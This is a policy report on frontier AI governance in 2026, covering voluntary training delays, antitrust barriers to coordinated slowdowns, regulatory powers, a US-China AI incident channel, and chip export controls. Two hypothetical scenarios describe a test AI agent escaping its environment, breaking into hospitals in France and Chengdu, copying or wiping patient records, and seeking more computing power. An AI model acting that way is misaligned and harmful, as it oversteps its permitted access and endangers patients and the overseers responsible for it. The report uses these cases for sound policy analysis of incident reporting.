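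Anthropic has since taken some smaller steps alone. On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law to slow recursive self-improvement and listed steps Anthropic was already taking. It had postponed the main training of its next model from November to January at the earliest. Lotz (2026) led her Axios report, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, with the delay, which was reasonable because delaying a training run costs a company more than publishing an essay. According to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* in The Straits Times, the delay freed staff for security work, and they found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in internal systems. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

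Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future models. Amodei suggests that the law require 60 to 90 days. The difference gives a rough idea of how much restraint Anthropic thinks it can manage on its own.

The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the voluntary offer almost laughable. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models separate the start of runaway self-improvement from a critical level of ability. Under the offer, six waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days. Under the proposed law, six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to between 12 and 18 months, which is close to the extra year or two that Amodei wanted in September. Häggström's criticism is therefore fair when applied to the voluntary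 offer but weaker against the proposed law.

Both totals are upper limits, however, because during each wait a company can keep doing research with its previous model, which may be nearly as good. A waiting period also doesn't limit the size of each step. Häggström wants developers to stop altogether, and he compares Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

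### Can competitors agree to slow down?

If one company cannot risk waiting 90 days alone, several could promise to wait together, but American antitrust law makes such a promise legally risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. When competitors agree to limit output, courts usually condemn the agreement without weighing its benefits, and a pact to postpone the next generation of models looks a lot like an agreement to limit output. Companies that break the law risk criminal fines, and injured customers can sue for three times their losses.

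Safety is a poor defence in antitrust cases. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from shoddy and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the defence that competition itself was the danger. AI companies would be making much the same argument if they defended an agreement among themselves on the grounds that racing to develop AI is dangerous.

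Competitors can write common safety standards, such as a shared test for dangerous abilities, with fairly little legal risk, because courts weigh the benefits of a standard against the harm to competition. They can also campaign jointly for a law, which the courts protect as petitioning the government. Agreeing on a shared calendar for training runs is legally risky. This matches Amodei's vaguer statement that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need the government's support.

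Governments could give that support in several ways. The Justice Department can tell companies by letter that it does not intend to challenge a plan, although the letter would not stop a private lawsuit. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the president can sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence, and companies that follow an approved agreement gain a defence against antitrust claims. Congress could also write an exemption. The simplest option is a legal rule that makes every developer wait the same length of time, since companies that obey it have not made an agreement with each other.

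Even with an American exemption, companies that sell in Europe would still be subject to EU law, which also prohibits agreements that limit technical development, except those that bring enough benefit to consumers. Antitrust law is therefore an obstacle to companies agreeing among themselves to slow down, but it does not justify vague safety policies or keeping evaluators out.

### Who would profit from the rules?

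Amodei runs a company that sells what he wants to regulate, and his critics on the right think this explains his campaign. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an opinion piece on a conservative website, points out that Anthropic had just gone public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. It accuses him of wanting rules that slow his competitors and evaluators who come from a movement that Anthropic, its investors and people close to him have funded. Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026), in National Review, describes a chilly reception for his proposals outside Anthropic.

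The waiting period is an odd rule for a market leader to invent if it only wants to protect its lead, because Anthropic's version applies to models that advance the frontier and so restricts whoever is ahead. A competitor a few months behind could use its own new models at once and catch up. Other parts of Amodei's plan fit the accusation better. Audits, risk reports and resident evaluators cost a similar amount whatever a company's size, and a company worth $1.5 trillion can easily afford them. A law could address this by exempting developers below some level of revenue or compute, as California's does.

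Hot Air's complaint about the evaluators is more serious, though it relies heavily on personal connections and does not show that any evaluator softened a finding. Anthropic's stated policy is that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially. But Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their own evaluators. Personal connections would matter much less if a public body licensed the evaluators, assigned them to companies and paid them from a levy on the industry. Amodei supports part of this arrangement, since he would let the government either run the mandatory tests itself or license others to run them.

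Critics on the left think Amodei asks for too little. The Democratic congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw AI "too powerful for humans to control", as Casar put it in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Amodei replies that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. That is a good reason not to pause alone, but it leaves open whether he would accept a pause that China joined.

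### The White House Accord

Trump's answer to the companies was to let them supervise themselves. On 29 September he and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, and they committed their companies to four layers of control, which IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* sets out:

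- controls that monitor a model during training and use, including for attempts to hack other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

These are sensible arrangements, and the third layer resembles Amodei's first step. But the accord is a single page with no legal force. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it establishes no common auditor or testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and decide what counts as a pass. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon came to the White House that day but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Trump called the text "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution".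 In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarized its terms for Axios as telling companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

The accord leaves open the possibility of turning its commitments into law. Trump also talked of a ten-member committee on AI safety, and in October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force". A president can create such a body in a day, but he cannot give it authority that Congress has not granted him. Trump is not using all the authority he already has. In 2023 Joe Biden issued an order under the Defense Production Act that made developers report their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. He could restore the reporting requirement without a vote in Congress, which would give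 the Force those reports to review.

### What officials can compel

Officials in some American states and other countries have firmer powers. Companies also make international pledges, such as the Paris call, but these are voluntary, like the accord.

| Place | What officials can do | In force | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union (AI Act) | Demand documents, test a model, require changes, have it withdrawn | Enforcement since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
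| California (SB 53) | Enforce published safety policies, receive incident reports | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York (RAISE Act) | Much as in California, with a new state office and faster reports | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| United States (White House Accord) | Nothing | Signed September 2026 | None |
| United Kingdom | Nothing specific to frontier developers; incident reporting is at the planning stage | – | None |
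| China | Refuse to register a public service, order its suspension | August 2023 | 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) in the gravest cases, under cybersecurity law |

The EU's powers are the strongest of these on paper. Its AI Office can obtain access to a model, including its source code, and can appoint independent experts to evaluate it. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", a category that by default includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer with annual revenue of $50 billion could be fined $1.5 billion in Europe, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation in California. But the EU has had these powers for only four months, and it has not yet shown that it would order a leading American model off the market while Trump is president.

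California's law is lighter. A developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP must publish information about its risks and report certain incidents. If it also earns more than $500 million a year, it must publish a safety framework and follow it. The attorney general can sue a company that breaks its own framework, but no official can stop a release. The law is also weak where a framework's promises are vague. thezvi complains that Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with the law while keeping its Responsible Scaling Policy, and he worries that less conscientious companies could easily game such documents. Illinois has also legislated on frontier AI.

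China's registration rules, which include a security assessment, give officials a power that Washington lacks, but the rules exempt developers that do not offer a service to the public. A Chinese company could therefore train a very capable model and use it internally without being subject to the rules. In practice, Beijing can pressure its companies in ways that no statute describes, which makes its promises easier to carry out but harder for foreigners to check.

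European and American law have a similar gap in how they cover companies' internal use of models. European duties apply mainly to models that a company places on the market, while developers in California report on the risks of internal use but don't need permission for it. This matters because developers will use a model to build its successor before selling the original. Amodei's proposed law would close the gap by requiring a risk assessment before training or internal use and letting the government block either.

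### Safety institutes and company consent

AI safety institutes, the state bodies that test advanced models, usually have far less power than regulators. Britain's AI Security Institute is among the most experienced in the world, yet it cannot make a developer hand over a model, wait for the test results or act on them. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also works through voluntary agreements. Only the EU's AI Office, which is a regulator as well as a centre of expertise, can compel developers to cooperate.

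A government that promises Beijing to test every frontier model needs at least the right to demand access and to delay a release until the tests finish. Voluntary testing has advantages, because companies share early models and confidential details more readily with a partner than with an official who might fine them, and an institute can start work without waiting for a legislature. But it fails when a company has a finding to hide or a launch date to meet, which is when testing matters most.

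Amodei has wanted something like this since at least June, when he proposed a regulator modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block or reverse releases, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The accompanying framework, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would also require every frontier developer to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator.

### Will Congress act?

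In an NBC exit poll in November, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the new Democratic majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. The new Congress meets in January.

That is a mandate for investigations more than for a law. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of both houses. The Democrats have neither, so a frontier-AI law needs either Trump's signature or many Republican votes. The Democrats also disagree among themselves. Some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would take business away from their own committees.

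A federal bill would also reopen the fight over pre-emption, which stops states from making their own rules on the same subject. In 2025 Republicans tried to pre-empt state AI laws without replacing them with federal ones. Amodei wants federal law mainly to set minimum standards that states can add to, and he does not want compliance to shield companies from lawsuits. Developers reasonably object to 50 different rulebooks, but most of the binding American rules on frontier AI now come from the states. Lau and colleagues expect states to move faster than Congress, since Democrats also took full control of six more state governments.

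A foreign negotiator will conclude that, until Congress acts, an American promise about frontier models depends on the president's existing powers, a patchwork of state laws and the goodwill of about six companies.

### An agent breaks into a hospital abroad

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent. The agent escapes its test environment, enters the network of a large hospital in France and copies patient records. Nobody is hurt. The company's staff find out on a Monday morning and tell the hospital at once. The deadlines then run as follows.

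| Who reports | To whom | By when |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital | French cybersecurity authority | Tuesday for a first warning, Thursday for a fuller notice |
| The hospital | French data-protection authority | Thursday |
| The company, under the EU's AI Act | The EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay"; Saturday if it follows the EU's code of practice |
| The company, under California's law | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, if the incident qualifies |
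| The company, under New York's law from January | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Thursday, if the incident qualifies |
| The company, under the White House Accord | Its own board committee | No deadline |

The two conditions in the American rows are important. In California, a "critical safety incident" generally involves death, injury, a catastrophe, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. An agent that quietly copies files in France may not qualify. New York's final text borrows heavily from California's, so it probably has the same gap. A Californian developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger.

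Even in Europe the company's duty is uncertain. The five-day limit in the code of practice covers serious cybersecurity breaches and binds only companies that have signed the code. If the agent ran on an unreleased model, the company's lawyers could argue that the Act did not apply.

If the agent had entered a British hospital's systems, the hospital would have had 72 hours to tell the data-protection regulator. The developer would have had no duty to tell the British government, although it might well have told the AI Security Institute voluntarily.

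If the hospital were in Shanghai, the Chinese government could know about the break-in within hours. Under rules in force since November 2025, Chinese operators of critical infrastructure must report a significant cyber incident within one hour, and most other network operators must do so within four. The American company might have no legal duty to tell the US government, so American officials could first hear of the break-in from China.

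In the opposite case, a Chinese company's agent breaks into a hospital in Ohio. China's reporting rules seem to be written for incidents on operators' own networks, and it is unclear whether a developer must report damage that its agent does abroad. The American hospital has up to 60 days to notify the federal health department of a large leak of patient records. Either government could therefore be asked to explain an attack it had never heard of. Developers should have to tell one named national office within a day whenever an agent enters someone else's system without permission. This would burden them very little and would give each government information to share when the other asks about an attack.

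## Opening a crisis channel between Washington and Beijing

A government that learns of a runaway AI agent within a day still needs a contact in the other capital. In September 2026, Washington and Beijing agreed on an incident channel meant to let one government warn the other of a serious AI accident or attack. They have published almost nothing about how it would work.

### From Geneva to the White House

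Joe Biden and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. Officials held the first round in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and discussed AI's risks and global governance, as China's state broadcaster CCTV recounts in *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026). The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions, and neither side announced a second round.

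The one concrete result came six months later, in Lima on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a paper for the American weapons laboratory Sandia, call this the most significant advance in a modest record. Neither side gave up much, since neither was known to be planning to let a machine launch nuclear weapons. But both governments put the promise in their own records, in nearly the same words.

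Trump and Xi revived the talks in Beijing in May 2026. On 20 September Bessent, the treasury secretary, met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan's offices in New York, where American officials proposed a dialogue that would also serve to report AI incidents. Bessent said he wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency", according to Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*

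Two days earlier, CNN had reported a near miss. Analysts at the US Special Operations Command had used a chatbot to process intelligence about a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and it wrongly reported that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and troops had assembled to board the ship before a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, suggests that this episode led to the incident channel. The timing is weak evidence for that, because the two leaders had already agreed on AI talks in May. The Pentagon also declined to comment on CNN's account. Still, if the troops had boarded the ship, Washington would have needed a quick way to tell Beijing that it had acted on a chatbot's mistake.

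### What each government wrote down

At the end of Xi's state visit, each government published its own list of results. The White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's state news agency, Xinhua, published *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), in which AI is the seventh of eight points.

| Subject | American text | Chinese text, translated |
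|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-US artificial intelligence dialogue" |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | to discuss "AI-related risks and benefits" |
| Next meeting | "by November 2026" | "in November this year" |
| Channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a communication channel for AI incidents" |

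The two texts match closely except for the name. Asked about the American claim that Xi had accepted "super intelligence", China's foreign ministry said only that it "attaches importance to the US side's position and respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* The ministry politely avoided adopting the term. The difference in terms could cause trouble later if an American official uses "SI incident" for any chatbot accident and a Chinese official takes it to mean something far more advanced.

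Neither text defines what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, immediately pointed out that nobody knew what would be serious enough to use the channel or what each side would tell the other.

Xinhua's longer account of the leaders' talks on 24 September, *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), goes further than the list of results. Xi repeats his usual call for human control and adds that the two countries can jointly prevent the misuse of AI. Trump says that they should strengthen cooperation because AI concerns humanity's future. These remarks were made in conversation and are not binding.

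It is also unclear whether the channel exists yet. Kevin Rudd, interviewed by CCTV as head of the Asia Society, said he understood that it was already running. A week earlier, Huxiu had described it as still a concept, with no Chinese body publicly in charge. Bessent's speech in New York on 10 November fits Huxiu's account better. He told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the two sides had agreed to establish a direct line for alerts, and Hong Kong's Phoenix Television, in *贝森特：美方将在APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”事宜* (2026), reported that he hoped to build it with China.

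According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Neither September text covers this subject. At the same dinner, the Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, called in general terms for more cooperation in trade, technology and culture.

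### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again for an hour on 19 November, on the sidelines of the APEC summit. Trump told NBC afterwards that they had agreed it was good to have at least minimal guardrails. HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ* reported that when the interviewer asked what "minimal" meant, Trump said they had not discussed definitions.

Bessent was more specific the next day. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as telling CNBC that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". He then said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first statement covers every military decision, while the other two cover only major actions or operations. A drone that chose its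 own target on a routine patrol would violate the first but might be allowed under the others.

The public Chinese account contains none of the three. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which follows Xinhua, Xi asks for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI that "always remains under human control", but he doesn't mention military decisions. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* confirms that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement. The leaders did put other sensitive military matters in writing that day. Together with Russia, they issued a declaration that promised dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

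The evidence doesn't show whether Xi agreed to Bessent's version in private or Bessent turned a general remark about human control into a military promise. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), published on the technology site TechRadar on 28 November, reported that neither side had yet explained how the understanding would work. Until Beijing repeats the promise, it is best to treat it as one American official's description of a conversation.

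A written version would also need firmer wording than human involvement, such as the human control that Biden and Xi promised in 2024. People were involved at every stage of the cargo-ship affair, and they nearly boarded the ship because they believed what a chatbot had written. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make. He also said that the Chinese armed forces want AI to act faster than their opponents, and careful human review takes time.

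Such definitions may fit better in a separate military agreement. Xinhua reported in September that the two armed forces would sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible.

### Two lines that worked and two calls that failed

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Americans needed about 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments agreed on a direct line in June 1963 and opened it that August. The line carried encrypted text, which gave translators time to work and kept leaders from reacting to a tone of voice. It was never a telephone, as CCTV notes, although it is popularly remembered as the "red telephone."

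The hotline proved useful in the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship, President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft heading for the area were going only to investigate. An AI incident channel would similarly let one side explain an alarming event before the other misreads it.

The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 dealt with smaller dangers. American and Soviet warships had been harassing each other and sometimes colliding. The agreement required captains to keep clear of each other, banned mock attacks and gave ships a set of signals. Officers from the two navies met every year to review incidents, and kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Dangerous encounters became less frequent, even though the agreement contained no penalties. It helped that both navies faced the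 same danger and that professionals ran the meetings largely out of public view. AI is harder to cover with such an agreement because a navy commands its own ships, while private companies run most of the AI agents that might cause an incident.

The United States has struggled to reach Chinese officials by phone during crises. On 1 April 2001 an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing there. For hours American diplomats in Beijing could not get Chinese officials to take their calls. On 4 February 2023, just after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, the Pentagon asked for a secure call between the two defence ministers. China refused, and its defence ministry later said that the Americans had not created the right atmosphere for talks.

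The telephones worked on both occasions. In the first case, Chinese officials probably did not want to speak before their leaders had decided on a position, and in the second they refused as a protest. Chinese officers have also long suspected that crisis arrangements encourage American forces to operate close to China's coast. A better line would not have helped with any of this, but a channel for written alerts might. A duty officer could confirm receipt of an alert without admitting fault or negotiating, and the information would arrive even if nobody in power wanted to talk.

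### Five choices for the designers

Washington and Beijing first need to agree on which incidents call for an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger is an autonomous agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to look for serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Before the September summit, Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* raised the possibility that a government would also give notice when its own system did something the other could mistake for an attack.

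Triolo's trigger would catch problems early but could overwhelm the staff with reports. Huxiu cites a British research group that counted 306 cases of AI slipping out of control in July 2026, or about ten a day. Many were probably minor, and most would not have crossed between the United States and China, but even a tenth of them would mean about one alert a day. Chan's trigger would produce far fewer alerts, but some would come too late to stop the damage. The two triggers could work together if technical staff exchanged routine reports of intrusions and kept the urgent line for harm or a likely misunderstanding.

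Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, divides incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks that use AI. This division is sensible for planning responses but a poor test for sending an alert, because in the first hours the victim usually cannot tell an accident from an attack. The trigger for an alert should depend on what happened, whatever the cause. It also matters who applies the trigger. According to Huxiu, the governments have not settled who decides what counts as a serious threat to national security, and China does not want the United States to define the term alone.

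The International Health Regulations offer a model that Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, would probably welcome. Officials ask whether an outbreak is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread abroad and whether it might lead to limits on travel or trade. If they answer yes to any two of these questions, their government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours. Washington and Beijing could write a similar list for AI, so that neither had to accept the other's judgement. But the rule does not guarantee candour. The WHO first learned of the Wuhan outbreak in December 2019 from a notice on a local website.

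Triolo thinks the channel needs dedicated technical staff, perhaps at existing safety institutes or new regulators. So far the Treasury has led for the Americans and a vice premier responsible for the economy has led for the Chinese. They were well placed to reach the deal, but neither office is an obvious one to call about a cyberattack in the middle of the night. Sisson says word of the gravest incidents, those that touch nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure, should quickly reach both leaders.

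Speed depends on practice as well as technology. The 1963 hotline's operators sent each other test messages every hour, so they would soon have noticed a fault or an absent operator. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, calls for routine contact in the title of Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (2026). Its CATALINK project aims to build a resilient global communications system for preventing conflict. Resilience matters because an AI agent attacking networks could disable the ordinary lines that officials would use to discuss the attack.

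The most delicate choice is what to disclose. Triolo told VOA that how long the channel lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. A useful first alert can be short. It needs to give the time of the incident, the systems affected, the network addresses involved, whether the agent is still active and whom to call. It can leave out how the model works and which software flaw it exploited, since a rival could use either. Replying is also easier if both sides agree beforehand not to publish what they receive.

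The last choice is what happens after the alert. The receiving side could acknowledge it within minutes, send a first answer within a few hours and give a written account within days. At a yearly meeting like the one between the navies, the staff could review the past year's cases and change the thresholds.

### The first 24 hours after a hospital fails

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, and the agent escapes and searches for more computing power. At 2 a.m. on a Wednesday in Chengdu, which is 1 p.m. on Tuesday in Washington, it takes over the servers of a large hospital there and wipes the system that holds patient records. Ambulances have to go to other hospitals.

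| Hours after the failure | Without agreed thresholds | With agreed thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The hospital reports the attack to the Chinese authorities | The same |
| 2 | Investigators trace the traffic to a data centre in Texas and suspect American intelligence | A Chinese duty officer sends an alert with the network addresses, and an American one confirms receipt within 15 minutes |
| 5 | The company notices its agent's activity, shuts it down and calls its lawyers | American officials ask the data centre who rented the machines, and the company finds and stops the agent |
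| 8 | Beijing summons an American diplomat, who knows nothing | Washington replies that a private company's agent caused the damage and that the company has stopped it |
| 16 | China publicly accuses the United States, which denies any involvement | The company sends instructions for restoring the hospital's systems |
| 24 | The company tells Washington, which has to correct its denial | Washington sends a written account with extracts from the agent's logs |

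Both governments learn the truth within a day, with or without thresholds. But without thresholds, they learn it only after a public accusation and a sincere but false denial, so Beijing has good reason to think the correction is a cover story. By then, Beijing might also have retaliated against an American network.

The better outcome requires more than an agreement with Beijing. The United States also needs a domestic reporting duty and a quick way for officials to find out who rented the machines, and Beijing has to believe the answer. A government that had really attacked the hospital could blame an escaped agent, and attackers could exploit a channel that accepted this excuse without evidence. The logs can provide that evidence, and an outside evaluator already working inside the company could help by confirming that they were genuine.

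### Experts who talk when officials do not

Unofficial meetings can prepare some of this. Diplomats call them Track 2 when the participants are private experts, and Track 1.5 when officials also attend in a private capacity. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University in Beijing began a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security in 2019, years before the governments met in Geneva. Since 2023 another series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, has brought together leading Western and Chinese scientists, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. At their Beijing meeting in March 2024, they proposed red lines, including one against AI copying itself without human approval.

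Camp and Bachman recommend bringing more scientists and engineers into such meetings, because they can identify technical problems and solutions, and giving the American national laboratories a large role. Although this advice comes from a national laboratory, it is reasonable, because an incident channel needs shared definitions that trade negotiators are unlikely to write well. The participants could also rehearse the Chengdu case without committing anyone. However, they cannot make a government answer a call, and it is hard to show that any official agreement came from their work.

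### Is this the most the relationship can bear?

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may be close to the most that can be achieved. According to VOA, he argues that the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. This is the problem of relative gains again. He still thinks a dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

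Lonergan reaches a compatible view. She classes the agreement with the confidence-building measures of the Cold War, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and lower the risk of accidental escalation. The agreement does not limit either country's AI or change the balance between them, and it has no means of verification or enforcement, so it would be a mistake to expect it to slow the race.

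In *習近平訪美｜華盛頓會晤勾勒中美人工智能共處新輪廓*, Li Yan, who directs the technology and cybersecurity institute at a Chinese state think tank, argues for the dialogue as a first step and proposes incident notices, red lines for high-risk behaviour and later cooperation on research and standards. Li also asks whether the two countries can find a way to control the pace of development together. Chinese officials have not raised this possibility, and one article does not change their policy, but the idea is unusual in an article that otherwise follows Xi's position so closely.

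This side has some historical support. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests less than two months after the hotline agreement, and the first limits on Soviet and American missiles came one day after the Incidents at Sea agreement. But negotiators had worked on both larger agreements for years, so the smaller ones did not cause them, and all four came from the same willingness to make deals.

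McGuire is probably right about the next few months, when neither government seems ready to accept a limit on its models. His argument applies less well to the channel, which doesn't require either side to give up an advantage. The talks have also continued despite disputes. They went ahead in September after American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models, and Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days after new American chip restrictions. A greater danger is that the channel depends on the people who negotiate over tariffs, and the trade truce ends on 10 January 2027. If the truce collapses, Beijing could stop answering alerts in protest, as it did when it refused the call in 2023.

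The two leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. The governments could show that the channel is real by naming an office on each side, publishing a short list of triggers and exchanging a test message.

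## Building a coalition around one great power

An incident channel leaves both countries free to race. Some American thinkers would rather build a lead with allies' help and then set the terms than wait for Beijing to agree to a limit.

Dario Amodei gave the best-known version of this strategy in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024, two years before he called for pacing. He proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure its supply chain, build AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking tools from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and share the other benefits with countries that supported it. Amodei hoped that more and more countries would accept this offer, until even the coalition's rivals preferred a share of the benefits to a contest they could not win. He added a limit in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January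 2026). According to The Decoder's summary, democracies should use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries.

As a way to make AI safer, the strategy depends on three claims:

- The coalition can keep a lead over China.
- The leading country will spend part of that lead on safety.
- Allies will follow, which they must, because the coalition needs their chip industries.

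### How far ahead is the United States?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Epoch combines many test scores into one index and measures how long a Chinese model takes to match each American advance. The estimate is almost a year old, so it doesn't cover the newest models.

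This gap is different from the lag between open models, which anyone can download and run, and closed ones, which stay on their developers' servers, though people often confuse the two. Epoch put the lag of open models at about three months in October 2025. The two comparisons overlap because China's leading developers publish many of their models and America's mostly don't. If an American company published its best model tomorrow, the open lag would vanish even though no Chinese laboratory had learned to build such a model. Epoch also used different methods for the two figures, so the difference between them isn't meaningful.

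The American lead may be longer than seven months if American companies' internal models are well ahead of those they sell. Distillation also lets a Chinese developer match an American model's test scores without being able to make the next advance. But Chinese companies may also be holding models back, and the lead could end overnight if someone stole the American models' weights.

### What a lead can buy

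Suppose a country is six months ahead and halves its pace for eight months. It makes four months' progress while its rival makes eight, so its lead shrinks from six months to two. In return, it gets four more months for safety work than it would have at full speed. Each extra month shortens the lead by a month. The leader would finish three months ahead if it started with Epoch's average gap of seven months, and would have no lead left if it started with the smallest gap, four months.

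A seven-month lead is too short for the extra year or two of safety work that Amodei wants, unless the rival also slows down. Export controls could make up some of the difference. If they cut China's pace by a quarter, China would make six months' progress in those eight months, and the leader would keep four months of its lead instead of two.

This calculation assumes that the rival's speed does not depend on the leader's. If Chinese companies advance partly by copying American models, a slower leader gives them less to copy, and the lead lasts longer. Automated research makes the lead less secure, because a rival that immediately uses each new model to help develop the next could close a two-month gap quickly. A government would also have to know its lead fairly precisely to slow down safely, and a range of 4 to 14 months is far too wide.

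### Selling older chips to China

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. Trump loosened the controls in December 2025 by allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's best, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The licensing rule published in January (Federal Register, 2026) limited shipments to China and Macau to half the number sold to customers in the United States. Buyers had to keep out unauthorised remote users, and an independent laboratory had to check every shipment. The government also charged a 25% tariff.

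Jensen Huang, who then ran Nvidia, argued that keeping American companies out of China would help their Chinese competitors. Opponents worried more about what Chinese developers would train on Nvidia's chips. Both sides assumed that China would accept the chips.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that very few of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached China despite US approvals, according to Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. In August, Beijing let the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent through under its own import licences. It required each company to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. By November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, and Nvidia announced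 that it had stopped shipping them. The company gave no reason, according to Financial Express (2026), in *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*.

Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of this family of chips to China in the quarter to October. That is $4,000 for each of the estimated 600,000 chips, a small fraction of the usual price. Either customers had not paid for most of the chips or the estimate is too high.

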